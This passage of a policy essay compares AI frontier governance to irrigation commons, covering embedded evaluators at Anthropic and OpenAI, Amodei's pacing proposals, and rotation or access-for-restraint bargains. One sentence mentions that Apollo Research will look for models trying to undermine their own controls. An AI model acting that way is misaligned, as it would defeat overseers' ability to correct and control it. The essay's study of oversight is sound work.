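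In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz compares a list of Anthropic's costly decisions, including delaying Mythos and supporting export controls, with a list by Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company. Calvin's list includes deals for $500 billion of computing power, heavy spending on faster AI research and the weakened scaling policy. Mowshowitz accepts that many of Anthropic's decisions were costly, but thinks other considerations left it little choice in several cases. Both lists can be accurate, since a leader can take a large share and still take less than it could, as head-enders did in the village games.

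Even Amodei thinks self-regulation is not enough, because a single company that breaks the rules could endanger the public, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. He wants binding laws, as in aviation and medicine.

### Guards whom the company chooses

In long-lived irrigation systems such as Valencia's, the monitors answer to the water users. Embedded evaluators are the nearest equivalent in AI, and their access has improved quickly.

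By mid-October, six employees of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, had offices, computers and internal access at Anthropic. Their access is roughly equal to that of the company's own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in public without revealing what the company removed. Other evaluators get less. SecureBio, a nonprofit reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report, needs approval to publish.

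OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on November 16. Apollo's team of six will spend four months inside the company, looking for signs that models try to undermine their own controls. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), OpenAI can withhold information for security, technical or commercial reasons and will choose which employees Apollo may interview. (The magazine's publisher has sued OpenAI.) Mowshowitz (*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, 2026) welcomes the program and praises the choice of evaluators, but says it does not meet Altman's pledge of employee-like access.

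AI evaluators clearly don't meet the canal condition of accountability to users. The companies choose their own evaluators and set the terms, so a developer that dislikes one could pick another next time. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) requires that evaluators hold no equity in the company, which removes an obvious conflict of interest but gives followers no say in choosing them. The evaluators also can't impose a fine or stop a training run, whereas Valencia's Water Court could punish a farmer within days.

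Six people may also be too few. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, the security consultant Jacob Krell contrasts them with the large resident teams who examine big banks, and expects METR's staff to spend most of their time just keeping up. John Strand, another security specialist in the article, calls the arrangement exactly the oversight people had asked for. The investigation of the Hugging Face attack supports Krell's worry. Its three researchers had six days on site and so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they considered less reliable than people.

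The evaluators do meet one condition better than the patrollers of Andhra Pradesh, who kept the records of water they might have sold. METR and Apollo Research can publish findings, and Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) stresses the evaluator's right to explain the limits of its work. METR works with Anthropic and OpenAI, so it could notice if either let its standards slip. That would help with a problem in Fudenberg and Koh's model, where hidden progress makes a safe pace harder to keep.

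Amodei's proposed law would supply some of what is missing. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models, and regulators could block a release or a training run. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports audits but asks who would decide whether a risk report is good enough, and doubts anyone could write requirements that a determined company couldn't game. A rule like the one for South Korea's canal patrollers would let governments or customers nominate the evaluators and renew their appointments each year. Evaluators could then report problems without losing their posts, and would be replaced if they missed them.

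### Burdens in proportion to benefits

The zanjeras and the huertas tie a farmer's duties to how much water he gets. An equivalent rule for AI would require a developer to do more safety work as its models become more capable. Amodei moves toward this by proposing a law limited to frontier companies and a block on models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching progress in safety.

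A rule for sharing canal water depends on a measure that everyone accepts. At Argali and Chherlung, that measure is the width of a notch in a weir, which farmers can see. The closest equivalent in AI would be computing power, because people can count chips and the hours they run. But Amodei prefers thresholds of capability, which are closer to the danger but harder to check. He proposes no figures in his essay and would leave the thresholds to a qualified agency.

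He does give a figure for another burden. A much more capable new model could not help develop the next frontier models for an initial 60 to 90 days, except in safety work. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. The cost depends on how much the new model speeds up research. If $r$ is the gain in speed and $w$ is the wait in days, the company loses about $rw$ days of work at its old pace:

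| Gain in research speed | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.4 days | 6 days | 9 days |
| 25% | 3.5 days | 15 days | 22.5 days |
| 100% | 14 days | 60 days | 90 days |

This burden usefully scales with the speed of self-improvement and is light when AI adds little to research. It also falls on the company that moves the frontier. But a follower could close in while the leader waits, so a company is unlikely to choose 90 days on its own. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the 14 days hopelessly inadequate. He assumes, optimistically, that six more generations of models would follow once self-improvement takes off. Six 14-day waits total 84 days, less than a quarter of the year or two that Amodei hoped to gain.

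An informal promise is also easy to break unnoticed, just as a farmer can open a canal gate at night when nobody measures the flow. Anthropic decides which research counts as safety work, and a better tool for inspecting a model could help with both safety and capability.

### Taking turns

Developers already overtake one another, but only through competition. A rotation rule would give each a turn to train or release the most capable model while the others waited. Such a rule depends on one turn giving no advantage in the next. A watercourse in Punjab meets this condition, since a farmer who irrigates on Tuesday has no advantage the following Tuesday. AI development falls far short of it, because a developer keeps what it learned and earned in its turn, and if its model speeds up its research, it starts the next turn further ahead.

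Developers might also neglect safety research until their turn came, as players neglected the canal under rotation in the village games. An agreement on who may release a product and when would look like a cartel. Amodei acknowledges that some forms of coordination are legally difficult and would need government support.

Taking turns works better for computing time. Users of a shared computer could divide the 168 hours in a week as farmers on a watercourse do, and the next user in line would notice an overrun at once. Universities or small countries could share a publicly owned cluster this way. This would help followers who are short of chips, but would not slow a company with its own data centers.

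### Access in return for restraint

Head-enders give tail-enders water in return for labor. An AI leader could similarly offer followers access to its best models, or a share of the profits, if they agreed not to race. Followers would accept if they valued the offer more than catching up and trusted the leader not to cut them off later. OpenAI's decision to end Cursor's access after a rival bought Cursor shows why they might not trust the leader.

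AI leaders have a reason to refuse access that head-enders don't have, because a follower can train a competing model on the leader's answers, a technique called distillation. Water doesn't help a tail-ender dig a new canal above the head-ender's gate. Amodei wants a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation, as Willison notes, and fears that authoritarian governments could build models more powerful than American ones. Safety methods are easier to share, because they lower the risk for everyone without giving away much of the lead. Amodei counts on rivals adopting published safety techniques, though he does not ask for restraint in return.

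The United States and China are furthest from this kind of bargain. Amodei wants to cooperate on safety but keep the export controls, so China would have to slow down without getting the chips that might make slowing down worthwhile. He has also said that any slowdown must not let China overtake the United States. But the two governments agreed in September to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to hold further talks. The channel could give early warning, though either government could stop using it, as India stopped sending Pakistan river data.
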